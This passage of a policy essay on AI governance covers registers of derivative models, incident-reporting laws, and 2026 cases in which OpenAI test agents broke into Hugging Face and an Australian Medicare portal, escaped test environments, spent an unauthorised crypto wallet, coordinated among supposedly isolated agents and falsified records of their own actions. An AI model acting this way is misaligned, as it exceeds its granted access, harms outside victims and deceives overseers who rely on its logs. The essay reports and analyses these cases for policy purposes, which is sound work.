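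That accuracy would fall in a search of a whole hosting site. Suppose a site has 100,000 models, of which 1,000 secretly descend from one registered model. A test that finds 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 850 descendants and 990 unrelated models. An authority would then need to test the weights before accusing anyone.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) identify derivatives of a model by a trace of the order in which it was trained on its data. Models tend to assign slightly higher probability to texts that came later in training, and some of this pattern survives in derivatives. If the original developer shuffled its data at random and kept a record of the order, it can check whether a suspected derivative shows the same pattern. In all but six of more than 40 derivatives of the Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of a pattern this strong arising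 by chance was around one in 100 million or less. The operator of a register could ask large developers to keep this record, which would take them little effort.

None of these results settles a dispute on its own. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between parts of Huawei's Pangu model and Alibaba's Qwen, and accused Huawei of copying, which Huawei denied. A high correlation is weak evidence of copying until someone has shown how often unrelated models reach it. Comparing weights also can't show that someone trained a model from scratch on another model's answers, because the two models started from different random weights. Even a perfect test would identify only the parent model, so the authority would still have to find out who made the derivative.

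### What registers of company owners found

Governments have more experience with registers of the people behind companies. Since 2016, most British companies have had to name anyone who controls more than a quarter of their shares or votes. The register is public, but for years officials hardly checked it. In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness analysed the data and found more than 10,000 companies that had named a foreign company where the rules required a person, and about 4,000 supposed owners under the age of two.

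Those errors were easy to spot. A false but plausible name is much harder to detect, and finding a missing entry requires a second source of data. Britain's newer register of foreign companies that own property can be checked this way, because the Land Registry separately records which companies own what. Advani, Poux and colleagues compared the two in *Catch Me If You Can* (2023) and found that essential information about the owners was missing or not public for about 109,000 of 152,000 properties in England and Wales, or 71%.

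The law allowed much of that gap. When a trust held the property, the public entry could name the trustee without naming the people who benefited. Stricter enforcement against companies that didn't file would therefore have revealed fewer owners than closing the gap for trusts. The one-third rule for models creates a similar problem, since even perfect compliance would leave almost all derivatives off the list.

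In November 2025 Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identity. Banks must also tell the registrar if their records on a customer don't match the register, so the registrar gets reports from a third party that needs the correct name anyway.

The United States, by contrast, has dropped most of its ownership reporting. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, which expected about 32.6 million companies to file in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the duty only for certain foreign ones, which removed more than 99% of the companies covered. Anyone who wants to hide behind an American company can now form one in Delaware, including a foreign owner who had planned to register an overseas company in the United States.

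### Who should have to register

The argument for registering only large developers is that they are few and can't easily hide. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would then occupy 10,000 chips for about 58 days. A company that can pay for this can also afford a filing, and it usually wants European or American customers.

Pollution registers also exempt small plants, and when Minnesota searched for missing reports, it found that those plants added little to total pollution. A small workshop's emissions are limited by its size, but someone who fine-tunes a powerful model for $1,400 gets nearly all of that model's abilities. Counting large developers therefore covers most of the training computation but leaves out most of the possible sources of harm.

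Companies that rent out computers could report large training runs, as Danish banks report their customers' interest to the tax authority. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. Such reports would help an authority find a developer who failed to notify it, but they wouldn't help it find derivatives. A fine-tuning run of 10²¹ operations takes eight chips less than four days, costs about $1,400 at $2 per chip per hour, and looks like thousands of other customers' work. If companies reported every job of that size, the authority would have to sort through a huge number of harmless entries, and much private research would be exposed.

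Hosting sites are better placed to record derivatives. California's rules for these sites concern marks, but a register's operator could ask a site to collect each uploader's contact details and the name of the parent model, and to run a descent test on its most downloaded models. If researchers found a dangerous fault in the parent, the site could warn everyone who had published a descendant. Uploaders who want to attract users already have a reason to name a well-known parent. If an uploader lied, the site could cite the false statement as grounds for removing the model.

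Critics of registration schemes object that only honest people register. That is largely true of derivative models, because an unregistered one works just as well. By contrast, foreign companies that own property in England generally can't sell it or grant a long lease unless they register, and Chinese developers need a filing number to offer an app openly. Uploaders would need something similar to lose, most obviously their place on a popular site, although they can quickly find another site, as they did when they moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face.

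The objection is weaker for large developers. They have customers and data centres in places where authorities can reach them, and outsiders can estimate how much computation a released model took to train. If authorities registered these developers and left hosting sites to record derivatives, they would have most of the names they could realistically use, though not those of people who download a model, change it and never publish the result.

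## Reports of AI incidents

Developers file incident reports after a model has failed, unlike register entries, which they file before anyone knows how it will fail. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems several times. Enough dates are public to check how quickly the companies noticed, whom they told, and whether any law would have required them to tell anyone.

### Who must report, and how fast

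California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports (statute text, Counsel Stack).

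The law covers few incidents. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined in a California State Assembly analysis as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

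New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe an agreement under which the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates slowly could therefore report later.

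The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a violation of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum number of victims. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for most other harm.

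| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU rules for the most advanced models, in force | The model's developer | The AI Office | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
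| EU rules for high-risk systems, in practice from December 2, 2027 | The system's provider | National authorities | 2 to 15 days |

The public will learn little from California's incident reports, so any effect on safety will have to come from what officials do with them. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, according to the bill text published by Sidley. The Office of Emergency Services only has to publish anonymised annual summaries, starting by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips.

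### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, told law enforcement, and described it publicly on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

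Paganini (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of the days in between. OpenAI's staff reportedly found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of July 18 and 19, after Hugging Face's announcement. The two companies first spoke around July 20, about nine days after the attack began. OpenAI said the Reuters report had several inaccuracies but did not list them. OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Neither account says OpenAI warned Hugging Face before Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself.

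Raphael Satter reports in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) that OpenAI's agents took over Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. A report on those near misses might have given Hugging Face weeks to prepare.

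At OpenAI's invitation, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand complete records of individual agents' actions, which no authority could have reconstructed from outside the company.

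OpenAI also set the scope of the outside review. It set the dates and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and how it had conducted its own investigation. It could remove non-public information before publication, although METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

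METR admits in a footnote that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls during editing, but it stands by its conclusions. METR was in a better position than the auditors in Gujarat, whose income came from the plants they inspected, but it too needs companies to invite it back. An authority with a legal right to the same records wouldn't need an invitation.

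### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's nineteen cases

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance, and retrieved data that was not public. Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia apparently did not notice that someone was in its systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

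| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | About September 19 | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It waited about four weeks before writing to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

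A legal deadline could have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by August 15, almost four weeks before the email. The 15-day rule would have required one by August 27. A deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. Avoiding the last nine days of delay would have required better staffing of the inbox.

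The two American laws probably would not have applied, because nobody died or was injured. They probably would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face either, for the same reason, although a lawyer could try to invoke the provision on deception. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. But the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits both cases better, but the Act may not cover models that a company has never released.

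By October 16 OpenAI had voluntarily published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In another, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, and the AI model grading its work did not consistently mark this as a problem.

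These cases are public because OpenAI kept logs, searched them later and decided to publish. Other companies may have found fewer cases because they searched less, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of which company is safest. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have outsiders examine the most serious ones.

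Australia's government now plans to make reporting compulsory. Its review of the Medicare breach recommended that it consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents.

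### How incidents with open-weight models became known

Someone who runs a downloaded agent at home can switch off the kind of logs that OpenAI searched. If the agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the operator has little reason to report it. Reporting would identify them to the police, and a reduced penalty is a weak incentive when staying silent carries so little risk. An honest hobbyist may not even know that the agent did anything wrong.

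Outsiders have usually found such incidents. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described malware that targeted officials and relied on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The attackers ran Qwen through Hugging Face's servers instead of on their own machines, so a company had at least some record of the requests.

A month later the security firm ESET reported finding ransomware built on an open-weight model from OpenAI. Somebody had uploaded the file to a public malware-scanning service. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype, and no victims were known. ESET had identified the model correctly, but it couldn't tell from the file who had made it or why.

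In 2023 analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that runs a reporting hotline, confirmed almost 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child abuse on one dark web forum in a single month. They warned that offenders could download open image models and run them offline, where no company would see the requests.

Hosting sites also have incidents. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI release on Hugging Face recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours and installed malware on Windows computers that ran it, according to Martinez (2026). The security firm HiddenLayer exposed it. The harm came from malware, not from a model's behavior, but it shows how many people a hosting site may need to warn at once, and that an outside firm can notice a problem before the site does.

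All of these incidents became known because they left something for others to find, such as a file or a public post, so they are weak evidence about how often open-weight models cause harm. If someone ran an open-weight model on a home computer to defraud one pensioner over the phone, the case would probably not appear in any record of AI incidents, even if the victim went to the police.

### Who could report instead

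Third-party reports can replace some of what an anonymous operator leaves out, but each possible reporter sees a different part of the incident.

| Possible reporter | What it can often see | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The harm and when it happened | The model and its operator |
| Hosting site | Uploads, accounts and models run on its servers | What people do with downloaded copies |
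| Content platform | Posts, accounts and how far they spread | How someone made the content |
| Security firm | Similar files or attacks at several victims | The operator's name and purpose |

Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent but didn't know whose it was. Ordinary victims know less. The public reporting channels in California and New York are for incidents with models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and victims could hardly tell whether a model met that threshold. A simpler form, on which victims stated only what happened, when, and why they suspected AI, would be more useful. Officials could then compare these reports with those from hosting sites and security firms.

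The original developer may also have to report. According to the New York governor's memo on the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model, the developer may describe in its report the limits of what it knows about the incident. That is fair to a company that publishes open weights, which may first hear about an attack from the news. Its report could still help, because the company can test whether the original model has the same fault and warn others who have built on it.

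### Banks and the cost of too many reports

Regulators could respond to the 2026 incidents by requiring reports of almost everything. American banks have had such a duty for decades. They must file a suspicious-activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime, and can be fined if they miss one. They filed about 81,000 reports in 1997 and 523,000 in 2005. In fiscal year 2023, all the financial institutions covered by the rules filed about 4.6 million.

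Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains how higher fines can make such reports less useful. Suppose a bank spends $50 to file a report and is fined $5,000 for missing a real case. It will report any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $500,000, that threshold falls to 0.01%. The number of reports might then rise from 200 to 5,000, but the real cases among them only from 20 to 22. Investigators who have time for 200 reports, and can't tell which are serious, would find 20 real cases under the lower fine and about one under the higher.

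Takáts points out that American fines and reports rose together while money-laundering prosecutions fell. Other changes could have contributed to that fall, but the mechanism is plausible, and a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, is consistent with it. At the typical bank, only about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates how much the reports are used, since investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to give them a reason to filter out weak cases.

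AI developers could file even more reports. OpenAI searched billions of runs, so software that flagged one run in a million as a possible rule violation would produce thousands of reports. California avoids this with a reporting threshold so high that it probably excludes the Medicare breach. A better threshold would require developers to report promptly whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, even if no one is hurt. Developers could report minor misbehaviour inside their own test environments as quarterly totals.

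### Telling the people at risk

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to an authority, but it doesn't generally require them to tell victims. By contrast, California's data breach law, in force since 2003, requires organisations that lose certain personal data to notify the people affected, who can then freeze their credit or watch their bank accounts. Most other states soon copied it, but in different years, so researchers could compare states with and without such a law.

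*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study had found no statistically significant effect, so the evidence is not strong. The estimate could also be too low, because people who receive a breach notice may check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

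A modest benefit is unsurprising, because a notice helps only if the recipient acts on it and the thief hasn't already used the data. An organisation with a security team can do more with a warning than a consumer can. Services Australia began strengthening its systems within days of seeing OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had written on August 12, the agency could have started four weeks earlier. A duty to notify the affected organisation directly, at a monitored contact point, would probably have helped more in this case than sending another copy of the report to an American regulator.

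### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

An authority can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose companies report 60 AI incidents in a year, outsiders find 40, and 12 are on both lists. The authority then knows of 88 different incidents. Companies reported 12 of the 40 that outsiders found, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 divided by 0.3, or 200. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

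60 × 40 / 12 = 200

By this estimate, 112 incidents are missing from both lists. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 120 to 265, and the error could be larger if the method's assumptions are wrong.

The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more or less likely to appear on the other. OpenAI reportedly searched its logs after Hugging Face's announcement, so the second report may have depended on the first. Suppose six of the 12 shared incidents reached the companies' list only because outsiders had exposed them. Without that prompting, the companies would have reported 54 incidents, six of them also on the other list, and the estimate would be 54 × 40 / 6, or 360.

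Defectors can also make the estimate too low by causing incidents that appear on neither list. If anonymous operators of open-weight models caused 100 more incidents that they didn't report and outsiders couldn't find, the true total in the first example would be 300. The estimate would still be 200, because it depends only on the lengths of the lists and their overlap.

The method can count incidents caused by noncompliant actors if outsiders find them as easily as everyone else's. Suppose companies caused 100 of the 200 incidents and reported 60 of them, while anonymous operators caused the other 100 and reported none. If outsiders found a fifth of each group's incidents, they would find 40, including 12 that companies had also reported. The formula would correctly give 200. An authority that wants a better count should therefore pay for searches that don't depend on companies' cooperation.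 It could, for example, ask a random sample of hospitals and small businesses whether they had suffered an incident.

### Leniency for those who come forward

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI had already published a detailed technical report on the attack. A plaintiff needs evidence of missed warnings to prove that an attack was foreseeable, so lawyers at other companies may advise writing less about future incidents, or not searching old logs at all.

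That is a reason to protect reports, but not to excuse everything a company reports. If a report gave complete immunity, a developer could run dangerous tests and avoid liability simply by reporting them afterwards. Hugging Face would have to bear its own losses, and OpenAI would have less reason to prevent another attack. The July attack wouldn't have stayed secret for long even if OpenAI had said nothing, because the victim had already called the police and published an account.

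The argument for leniency is stronger in the Medicare case, where the victim apparently didn't know about the breach until OpenAI wrote to it. OpenAI disclosed the breach without any promise of leniency, though it was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and might have looked much worse if the breach had emerged later.

American aviation has a workable compromise. Pilots and others can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. People file around 100,000 reports a year. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

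A similar rule for AI could waive state fines for near misses and minor intrusions that a developer reports within 72 hours of finding them, while leaving victims free to sue for their losses. Deliberately hiding an intrusion should carry a higher fine than the intrusion itself. The rule should also require companies to keep logs and search them regularly, so that they can't avoid discovering incidents. An anonymous operator would ignore the rule, since even a full waiver requires giving a name. But the authority would still learn from developers' reports about faults that the operator's model shares with commercial ones, and could warn hospitals and agencies before someone exploits those faults from home.
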